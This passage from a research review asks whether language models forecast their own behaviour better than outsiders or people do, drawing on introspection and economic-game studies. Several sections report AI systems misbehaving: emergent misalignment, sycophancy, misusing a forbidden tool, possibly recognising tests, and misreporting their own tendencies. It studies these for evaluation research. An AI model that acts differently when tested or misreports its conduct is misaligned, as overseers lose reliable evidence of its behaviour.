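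Training can change self-descriptions as well. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after further training. They rated themselves as more harmful without seeing examples of their behavior, and the ratings fell back after more training made them safer. A fixed picture of AI assistants wouldn't produce these shifts. But a model that has learned to give harmful answers might describe any AI as harmful, so the generic-agent question would be a useful control here too.

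### What the results may not cover

None of the nine evaluations is a dictator or trust game. The findings on lying and misuse are a reason to doubt self-forecasts in honesty tasks, but it is less certain that they apply to giving. Many models split money evenly, so models may differ little from one another in a dictator game.

Games between several players may give models more opportunity to show self-knowledge. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games and found that their behavior differed substantially. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that self-descriptions are generic because models learn from text about AI assistants and ordinary training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues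 that self-knowledge may develop anyway, because agents in strategic encounters have to model others who are modeling them.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in any of the 24 agentic misalignment situations, each run 20 times. They may be safe in such situations, or they may have detected that the scenarios were artificial. In the second case, a forecast that correctly predicted misbehavior outside a test would be marked wrong, and a forecast of no misbehavior would be marked right.

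## Can a model be trained to forecast itself?

Ordinary training may do little to teach a language model about its own habits, but researchers can try to teach it directly. They record what the model does, turn the records into questions about the model with known answers, and finetune it (train it further) on those examples. If the model then forecasts itself well in new situations, it may have privileged access, or it may have learned a pattern that any observer could have learned from the same records. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations, and later studies have copied, adapted and criticized it.

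### An outsider with the same evidence

The experiment uses two models. M1 is the model whose behavior both of them forecast, and M2 is the outsider.

1. Give M1 a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and record its answer.
2. In a separate conversation, ask M1 about one property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. (If the question asked for the whole answer, M1 could ignore the rest of the question and just continue the list.)
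3. Finetune M1 on about 30,000 such questions with the correct answers.
4. Finetune M2 on equally many questions about M1's answers.
5. Test both models on types of prompt that neither saw in training.

The models have to answer without reasoning step by step. M2 has as many examples of M1's behavior as M1 does, so if M1 forecasts that behavior better than M2, the examples alone can't explain the difference.

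| Model to forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model forecast its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4 also had an advantage in forecasting itself, but the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy at forecasting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 training examples.

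Before finetuning, the models were about as accurate as always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time before finetuning and 49.4 percent after. But models that had not been finetuned failed to give a usable answer to about half of the questions, often because they refused, and these failures counted as errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give usable answers.

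Later models without this training didn't do much better. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to predict which words they would associate with a given word. The best model scored 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also asked each model whether it would answer or refuse various requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32 percent of the time. For nearly every model, most of the errors came from requests it said it would refuse but then answered, as judged later by the model itself.

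Binder and colleagues also checked whether M1 had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior. They took a GPT-4o they had already trained to forecast itself and changed its behavior by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no information about the change. On prompts where its answers changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. This suggests that its forecasts had at least partly changed along with its behavior.

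### Forecasting moral choices

Some of the prompts were moral or economic choices. In one, a company can raise its prices significantly, and the model either approves or objects that this would be unfair to customers. The model also answers a separate question about whether it chose the more wealth-seeking option. This question is sometimes worded in the past tense, but the conversation contains no earlier choice, so the model's answer is a forecast of its own behavior.

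The training examples covered choices about wealth and power. The test used other choices, such as whether to cut corners on quality to raise this quarter's profits, or whether to save oneself in a disaster or risk one's life for others. The models therefore had to apply what they had learned about themselves to a different kind of moral choice.

The accuracies in the table average these choices with questions about letters, vowels and even numbers, so Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o doesn't measure its advantage on moral choices alone. The advantage held for most of the properties tested. Binder and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts with how answers varied over repeated runs. For the second letter of the next animal, Llama's forecast probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama, but Llama had no clear advantage on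 the moral choices.

Llama also had no privileged access when forecasting its own sycophancy. After training, it predicted whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same task, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5 percent accuracy. Training made Llama's forecasts useful, but another model could learn to make them just as well.

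The models also failed to forecast properties of long answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model forecasts itself by internally computing how its answer would begin and then determining the property from that. If so, a gift in a dictator game should be among the easier things to forecast, because the answer is a single number, while a negotiation over several rounds should be much harder.

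### Risk-takers and random preferences

A model may also learn to describe its behavior without any training on questions about itself. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by finetuning models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse economic choices. The models then accurately described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the conversation pointed to the answer. These self-reports describe a general trait, so they don't specify which gamble a model would take.

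A model trained to take risks may call itself risk-seeking because it has some access to its own tendencies, or because the training made talk of risk more likely in general. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes the second explanation more plausible. It reports that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduces the effect. A single change could easily affect both the model's choices and its description of itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) attributes the gap between models' reported and actual risk-taking to the geometry of their internal representations.

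Plunkett and colleagues wanted descriptions too detailed for a general shift of this kind to produce. They made up 100 characters, each of whom chose between two items of one type, such as condos. The items differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100 for that character. The character always picked the item with the higher score:

score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅

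where wᵢ is the weight on an attribute and oᵢ is how much of it the item has. For example, a character with a weight of +80 on natural light and −40 on ceiling height prefers bright rooms with low ceilings. Because the weights are random, general knowledge of what people like is no help in guessing them.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. They then had the models make new choices as each character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

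| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Without any finetuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After finetuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further finetuning on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models practiced on half of the characters and were tested on the other half. The practice also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation researchers have measured in people is about 0.80.

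Anyone could use the formula above to calculate forecasts of particular choices from these weights, though the weights aren't forecasts themselves. The same design would work for generosity. Experimenters could train a model to put a random weight on another player's money, then ask it how much it would give.

The comparison with the untrained models rules out guessing from general knowledge. However, a second model that studied the same choices might describe the first model's preference weights just as accurately, and the researchers didn't test this. Both trained models learned weights close to the ones the researchers had set, so I expect either could describe the other's preferences about as well as its own.

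### Would a near-twin forecast just as well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that M1 may forecast itself better than M2 does because M2 is a very different model. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and continue sentences differently, and finetuning may not remove those differences. Swapping the two models' roles doesn't answer this objection, because each model still resembles itself more than it resembles the other. To show privileged access, M1 would have to forecast itself more accurately than a nearly identical model forecasts it.

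Song and colleagues made this comparison with 21 open models, without finetuning any of them. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences, the researchers calculated which sentence each model was more likely to write, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

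The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but the match didn't improve further when the two were the same model. The result was similar when the models chose which of two words better continued a text.

This doesn't refute the finetuning result, since Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. But it shows that their experiment leaves open whether M1's knowledge of itself is private. That gap matters because Karvonen and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found that two small models trained on one model's data predicted that model equally well. Finetuning M1's near-twin on M1's answers would settle the question. If the twin predicted M1's answers as well as M1 did, M1's forecasts would still be accurate, but the knowledge behind them would not be private.

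### Stored descriptions and monitoring

Even if M1 beat its near-twin, it might not be observing its own decisions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model introspects in a strong sense only if its report depends on internal states that an observer couldn't work out from the prompt, and comes from a representation about those states, such as "my answer was a guess". Every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, so that dependence alone isn't evidence of self-monitoring.

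On this view, a model that works out its answer internally and reads off the second letter has privileged access, but it is only answering as usual and then taking one more step. The reports of random weights may have an even simpler explanation. While learning the choices, a model may have stored a description such as "this character likes natural light", which it can later repeat without monitoring any decision. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether their models introspect.

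A model can also appear to introspect when it is only reading the prompt. Singh and colleagues reexamined an experiment in which a model sorted short descriptions of everyday behavior, some of it immoral, into two groups. The original researchers had defined the groups by the model's internal activity, and they took its success as introspection. But the groups largely matched the moral and immoral descriptions, so the model could sort them by their content. When Singh and colleagues made the groups arbitrary, accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the larger group.

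The best evidence that models can detect their own internal states comes from experiments that plant a concept in them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues later ran a similar test on four open models, which often reported planted activity when only the prompt was unusual. Those models may have detected that something was odd without identifying its source.

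A stored description can be as useful as monitoring to someone who only wants to know how much a model will give. But when the model changes, a stored description goes out of date, while a forecast that the model makes by working out its answer should change along with the answer. That kind of forecast needs the actual prompt, though, and as Binder and colleagues concede, anyone who has the prompt can run the model on it instead.

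### Explanations that predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues offer a partial reply to these doubts, from models that had no special training in describing themselves. As described earlier, reading a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its next one. The researchers score that help as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

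If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent.

The models' own explanations brought a larger gain than an outsider's in all five model families, from 35.0 percent against 33.2 in Gemma 3 to 35.9 against 31.7 in GPT-5. The Gemma models don't reason before answering, so their advantage can't come from a private record of their reasoning. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related experiment in which both people and models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

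The advantage is consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points. Most of the benefit came from having any good explanation of the answer. The objection about near-twins also applies here, because the outside models all came from other families, and a closely related model might have explained the answer equally well.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was highest in the smallest models and about 6 to 9 percent in the leading ones. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. They may also be of little use for predicting generosity and honesty, although deciding whom a car should hit is very different from dividing $10.

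### Training moves the target

Finetuning a model on a record of its own behavior can change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar, who had found that untrained models' self-forecasts were mostly generic, measured this side effect in four models.

The researchers needed a habit that differs between models, and chose the tendency to say yes. Suppose a model agrees with ambitious statements 70 percent of the time when agreeing means answering "yes", but only 50 percent when it means answering "no". This 20-point difference is its yes-saying gap for ambition. They measured this gap for 151 categories of question and kept 40 out of the training. They finetuned each model on examples from the rest. Each example contained a few questions, and the model had to predict how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate.

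The table shows how the models' forecasts correlated with their gaps in the 40 new categories.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

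All four models learned to forecast themselves better. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior, as one would expect if it had learned an outdated record. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed the most, partly describes its old behavior, but its forecasts correlate more closely with its new behavior. The correlations can't settle the question, because a correlation ignores any shift that is the same in every category.

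For example, suppose a model gives $4 out of $10 in a dictator game, and we finetune it to forecast $4. Suppose also that finetuning it to forecast any amount changes its gift to halfway between that amount and $2. The model now forecasts $4 but gives $3. We can then finetune the original model to forecast $3 instead, record its new gift, and repeat.

| Round | Gift in the training record | Forecast | New gift | Signed bias |
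|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | +$1.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.50 | +$0.50 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.25 | +$0.25 |

The forecast matches the training record perfectly in every round, but it is higher than what the model now gives. This looks like an idealizing bias, even though the model has only learned outdated facts. With more rounds, the forecast and the gift would meet at $2. But if every round lowered the gift by another $1, the forecast would always be too high. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so it isn't known whether their models' forecasts and choices would have converged.

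Finetuning can also make a model easier to forecast without teaching it anything about itself. In the test of whether models treat applicants differently by demographic group, finetuning raised the correlation between Gemma's self-forecasts and its behavior by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them, so only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge.

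Even that gain was narrow, since none of the four models improved consistently at forecasting its sycophancy or its exam results. The closest of these tests to an honesty task measured misuse of a forbidden tool. When the models forecast from a description of the task, the correlation between forecasts and behavior rose from 0 to 0.35 for Llama but stayed at 0 for Gemma. When Llama saw how each task began, its correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.13.

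Blandfort and Pawar then repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, on 30,000 questions about single answers. Two of the four models show the pattern:

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single answers | 45.8% → 73.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% |
| Correlation of self-forecasts with conduct, from a description | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| The same, with the exact test items | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.24 |

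Training made the models much better at predicting what they would write in reply to a single prompt, but hardly better at predicting how often they would behave in a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, in what they label as interpretation, that a model's internal activity already contains information about its answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. Its activity at any one moment doesn't contain information about how often it lies or gives in across many situations, so training can only teach it that rate as a separate fact. If they are right, it should be easier to train a model to forecast how much it would give in one fully described dictator game than to forecast how generous it usually is.

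## Do models forecast themselves better than they forecast people?

A model's own choices may be much easier to forecast than people's. In a plain dictator game, for example, many models give about half, while people give anything from nothing to everything. A model could therefore forecast itself more accurately than it forecasts people even if it had no self-knowledge. No study seems to have checked both kinds of forecast against actual choices in the same games, so the evidence comes from separate studies of how models play, how people play and what models predict people will do.

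### People are a scattered target

Engel's meta-analysis of 616 dictator game experiments found an average gift of 28.3 percent, according to *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024). *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, about 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything.

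This spread limits how well anyone can forecast an individual. Suppose 100 people have $10 each, and 50 give nothing, 44 give $5 and 6 give everything. The average gift is $2.80. A forecaster who knows all this still can't tell what the next person will do. Forecasting $2.80 for each person gives an average error of $2.80, and no other single amount does better. If a model always gives $5, forecasting $5 gives no error at all. It is therefore fairer to compare forecasts of the model's average gift with forecasts of people's average gift, which a good forecaster could get exactly right.

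### Models are steady until the wording changes

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, had ten open models divide a pot of money and collected about 120 answers from each. Most of the models tended towards an even split, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the role the prompt gave the model sometimes made a large one, as the study's regression estimates for seven of the models show.

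| Model | Advises the player who divides the money | Plays that player, called "Player A" | Plays that player, called "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OLMo 2 could forecast its offer without being told which of these prompts it would get, but Mistral Small 3.1 could not. When Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

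Even some of the offers near half may not reflect generosity. Under the prompt's rules, the model kept the whole pot if the other player rejected its offer, so a rejection cost the model nothing. Yet Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent partly by writing that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting the other player would accept a tiny amount. Both explanations fit the ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so some models may have confused the two games.

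To compare the models with people, the researchers fitted a standard formula for inequality aversion. If a player offers a share p of the pot, up to half, the offer is worth

value = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

to that player. Here 1 − p is the share the player keeps, 1 − 2p is the player's lead over the other, and α measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Offering one more percentage point costs the player one point of money but shrinks the lead by two, which is worth 2α points. The best offer is therefore half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

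Llama 4 Maverick had an α of about 0.17. Gemma 3 always answered zero, so its α could not be estimated. For the other eight models, α ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7, so half was their best offer by a wide margin. Cook and colleagues compare these values with a human figure of about 0.42. A person with that α is close to the point where a small change in attitude or circumstances switches the best offer from nothing to half. This may partly explain why people are harder to forecast.

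Current models also vary less than people. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, had eight language models play the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and a game of risk, 50 times each. They compared the language models with decision models, a newer type of system that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The language models were better at picking the most typical human choice, but the four leading decision models came closer to the full spread of human choices than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons.

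The typicality test draws one choice by a model and one by a person, and the model wins if its choice is the more common one among people. A model can beat people on this test by always making the most common choice. By Engel's figures, a model that always gave nothing would win about 64 percent of the time, because it would win whenever the person gave something.

### Other games, other habits

In the ultimatum game, people offer slightly more than 40 percent of the stake on average. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.2, a small model. Most of the models gave very similar answers to repeats of the same prompt, but their answers changed when the stake or the players did. Llama 3.2, for example, offered about 13 percentage points less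 for every tenfold increase in the stake.

Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 percent on average, which is similar to what people offer. But with $10 at stake and another AI as the opponent, it offered about 92 percent when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person. A self-forecast of 44 percent would have almost no signed bias overall, but it would be far off in both of these situations.

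Models also choose consistently in the prisoner's dilemma, but they choose the less admirable option. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models each play a single round ten times. All except GPT-4o, the oldest, betrayed the other player essentially every time. In Epley and Dunning's experiment, 61 percent of students cooperated.

The researchers then told the models how similar the other player's decisions were to their own. Six models betrayed at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. Some models cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score without giving a number. A model that forecast its own choices from the game's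 rules alone would miss these effects.

How far a change of wording moves a choice should depend on how strongly the model prefers one option. Buchanan and Foster found in investment tasks that moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, changed the strength of models' preferences much more than their order. For two options whose scores differ by d, and a temperature of 1, their choice formula gives the higher-scoring option the probability

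P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If d is the log-odds that a model picks one of two options, then at d = 4 it picks that option with 98 percent probability, and a change of wording that lowers d by 1 only reduces this to 95 percent. At d = 0.2, the same change reduces the probability from 55 to 31 percent, so the model now usually picks the other option. Self-forecasts should therefore be least reliable when a model is nearly indifferent.

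### What models expect of people

Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries. For each one, they asked it to imagine 1,000 people in that country facing the decision and to estimate how many would make each choice. These estimates are forecasts of people's behavior, which the researchers could check against what participants had done. Bard and Bing, two other chatbots of the time, often misunderstood the task.

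The table covers the standard dictator game. The averages come from 94 experiments, and the other rows come from the 41 that reported how gifts were distributed.

| | GPT-4's forecast | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gave nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Gave half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it greatly overestimated how many people would give everything. Its error in the average gift was about 12 percentage points, which is the change that would result if 12 out of every 100 people switched from giving nothing to giving everything.

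GPT-4's forecasts were also too generous in other versions of the game. When players could also take money from the other person, people took more than they gave on average, but GPT-4 forecast that they would give more than they took. In a version with only two options, all or nothing, the researchers compared six verbs for the same choice. Only 5 percent of people chose the generous option when it was to "boost" the other person, but 29 percent did when the selfish option was to "steal". GPT-4's forecasts were far too high in both cases, at 36.8 and 55 percent, though it correctly forecast that "steal" would produce the most generosity.

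GPT-4's average forecast was also too high for studies that were online before its training data ended in 2021, so the error remained even when GPT-4 could have read the results. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) reports the same "optimistic bias" in the newer GPT-4o on a later version of the test. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from other tasks.

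Models may also forecast people by working out what they would choose themselves. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used thousands of choices between two gambles. In separate prompts, they asked models what a person would choose and, to simulate a participant, what "you" would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its forecasts of people correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. The correlation was 0.90 for its answers as "you" and only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

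GPT-4o thus seems to have mostly answered both questions with the better gamble. Its forecasts for monkeys were closer to what people chose than its forecasts for people were. A model that answers this way would forecast itself well and people badly, because the model, unlike people, follows the rule of choosing the better gamble.

A model can do well at a task and still be poor at predicting people's choices in it. *S1CogBench* (2026) compares these two skills in decision models. In one task, Nox played best of the open models but predicted people's choices worse than a forecast that gave every option the same probability. In another task, Nox was the best open model at both playing and predicting people's choices.

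### Training for approval

Developers train a base model to continue text from many sources, then usually train it further to give answers that human raters approve of, which produces an aligned model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each possible next move, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, and correlated it with what the person did. They didn't ask the models to state a forecast.

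| Setting | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games over several rounds | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first row combines results from four families of games, so the same pair can count more than once. Base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do. The margins were large. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest.

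Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment leads models to predict behavior that people endorse, which works in simple settings but fails once players start to retaliate or build reputations. That explanation fits the repeated games well. In the one-shot games, however, they measure how "normative" an answer is by its closeness to equilibrium play, in which no player could gain by changing only their own move. This standard can conflict with what people endorse. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, equilibrium play means betrayal, which raters would hardly endorse as fair or cooperative.

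None of these games is a dictator game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both aligned models, overestimated giving in that game, even though the results might suggest that aligned models forecast a one-shot decision like this better than base models do.

Training for approval could still explain why a model is better at forecasting itself than people. In a common mathematical description, this training changes the probability of each answer x as follows:

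new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is how much raters approve of the answer and β controls how far the model may move from its old behavior. Suppose a base model keeps everything with probability 0.6 and gives half with probability 0.4. If r/β is 0 for keeping everything and 2 for giving half, training multiplies the second figure by e², or about 7.4. The probability of giving half becomes

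(0.4 × 7.4) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 7.4) ≈ 0.83

The model is now easier to forecast because it usually gives half. If it uses the same altered probabilities to forecast people, it will overestimate how many of them give half. In this invented example, one round of training makes the model's own choices more predictable and its forecasts of people worse, without teaching it anything about itself.

### "Do you" follows "is it right"

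In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime was an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and the culprit ranged from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Each prompt ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

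On average, the models answered yes more than 90 percent of the time when asked whether an action was right and when asked whether they would take it, but only about half the time when asked whether people would. In one prompt, a best friend breaks into a house and takes the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend would be right, but that loyalty would keep people from doing it.

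The paper calls the answer about "you" the model's decision, but the models only answered a question and didn't report anyone. Their answers are closest to self-forecasts that nobody checked. The models may have answered the moral question again, or they may really act on their principles. To find out which, researchers would have to put a model in a situation where it discovers a crime and can report it.

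Nobody checked the forecasts of people against real behavior either. In a small pilot, four annotators read 80 of the scenarios and judged whether the crime should be reported. The scenarios fell in much the same order under the models' forecasts as under the annotators' judgments, and the two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. But the annotators were judging what should happen, so the models' agreement with them can't show whether about half of people would report such crimes.

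### A $10 example

Suppose a model forecasts that it will give $5 out of $10, and it does. It also forecasts that people will give $4 on average, but they give $2.80. The last column shows the error of a simple rule that everyone gives half.

| | Forecast | Actual gift | Model's error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| People | $4.00 | $2.80 | +$1.20 | +$2.20 |

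The model's self-forecast is perfect, and its forecast of people is $1.20 too high. But the perfect self-forecast is no evidence of self-knowledge, because the model's conduct and its forecast both happen to match the ideal, and the rule forecasts the model just as well. The model's forecast of people is evidence of some knowledge of them, because its $1.20 error is about 45 percent smaller than the rule's $2.20 error.

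If another model made the same two forecasts but gave nothing, as Gemma 3 did, its self-forecast would be $5 too high, while its forecast of people would still be only $1.20 too high. It would appear to forecast people better than itself, even though the forecasts are the same. Comparing the two errors in a single game therefore mostly measures how close the model's own choice is to an even split.

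This may also explain why models could differ from the students in Epley and Dunning's studies, who forecast their peers' giving more accurately than their own. Most people who predict that they will act ideally are wrong because they fall short of the ideal, but the same prediction would be accurate for a model that meets it, as OLMo 2 does.

### A study that could settle it

A better test would use the same model and the same set of games for both targets:

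1. Choose games in which the model's conduct varies or departs from the ideal.
2. In separate conversations, ask the model what it would do, what people do on average, and what one ought to do. Add the generic-agent forecast as a further control.
3. Have the model play each game many times, and have people play it with the same instructions and the same imaginary money.
4. Score both forecasts against both outcomes.

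The prisoner's dilemma is a good candidate for this comparison. Suppose a model forecasts that it will cooperate 90 percent of the time and that people will do so 60 percent of the time. If the model never cooperates, like most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested, and people behave like Epley and Dunning's students, its forecast of people is almost exactly right and its self-forecast is off by 90 points. The public goods game is another good candidate, because two of the models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Muse and Qwen, left their partners much less than their stated preferences implied.

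Using less familiar games would also improve the comparison. Cook and colleagues found that models often recognize the classic games and cite the research on them, so an accurate forecast of people may only show that the model has memorized a published average.

Researchers can test whether asking about "you" adds anything by scoring the model's forecasts of itself and of people against both its own moves and people's moves. If its forecasts of people predict its own moves across the games as well as its self-forecasts do, it has shown no special knowledge of itself. Researchers could also repeat Blandfort and Pawar's test of forecast differences, comparing the model with people instead of with AI agents in general. In the first $10 example, the model forecast a difference of $1 between its own gift and the average person's, and the real difference was $2.20.

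To compare the forecast and actual spread of choices, the study could use the Wasserstein distance, as Saxena and colleagues did. In a dictator game, this is the average amount by which the forecast gifts would have to change to match the actual ones. For the 100 people described earlier, a forecast that everyone gives $2.80 has no signed bias but has a distance of $2.80. A forecast that 50 give nothing, 44 give $5 and 6 give everything has a distance of zero.

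Ma came closest to this design. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1, played dictator games as characters with a given age, income and personality. In other trials, the same models predicted what a person with such a profile would give. Ma checked whether 14 factors, such as friendship with the recipient, affected the gifts in the same direction as in human studies. GPT-4o matched the human direction on two factors when playing and four when predicting, while Llama 3.1 405B matched it on ten in both.

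When playing, most of the models gave either nothing or half. Ma had to discard many answers with faulty arithmetic, including about 95 percent of those from the smallest Qwen model. The study records how both models and people played and includes a forecast of people, but no model forecast its own gift before playing, so the two types of forecast can't be compared.

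## Why do self-forecasts flatter, and how much is due to the wording?

A model may forecast better conduct than it shows because it is repeating an ideal, withholding information about its own behavior, or answering a question that differs from the task it later gets. How to correct the error depends on the cause. For example, better questions can improve the forecasts of a model that withholds information about its habits, but not those of a model that never learned what its habits are.

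Five explanations of idealizing bias lead to different predictions, although more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model repeats text about how AI assistants ought to behave | Forecasts for AI agents in general are as flattering as self-forecasts |
| Later training rewards admirable self-descriptions | The bias is stronger after that training than before it |
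| The model tends to agree with favorable statements | Reversing the statement removes the bias, and so does asking for a number |
| The model knows what it would do and misreports it | Indirect questions get more accurate answers |
| The model recognizes that it is being tested | The bias grows as the test becomes easier to recognize |

### Recognizing a test

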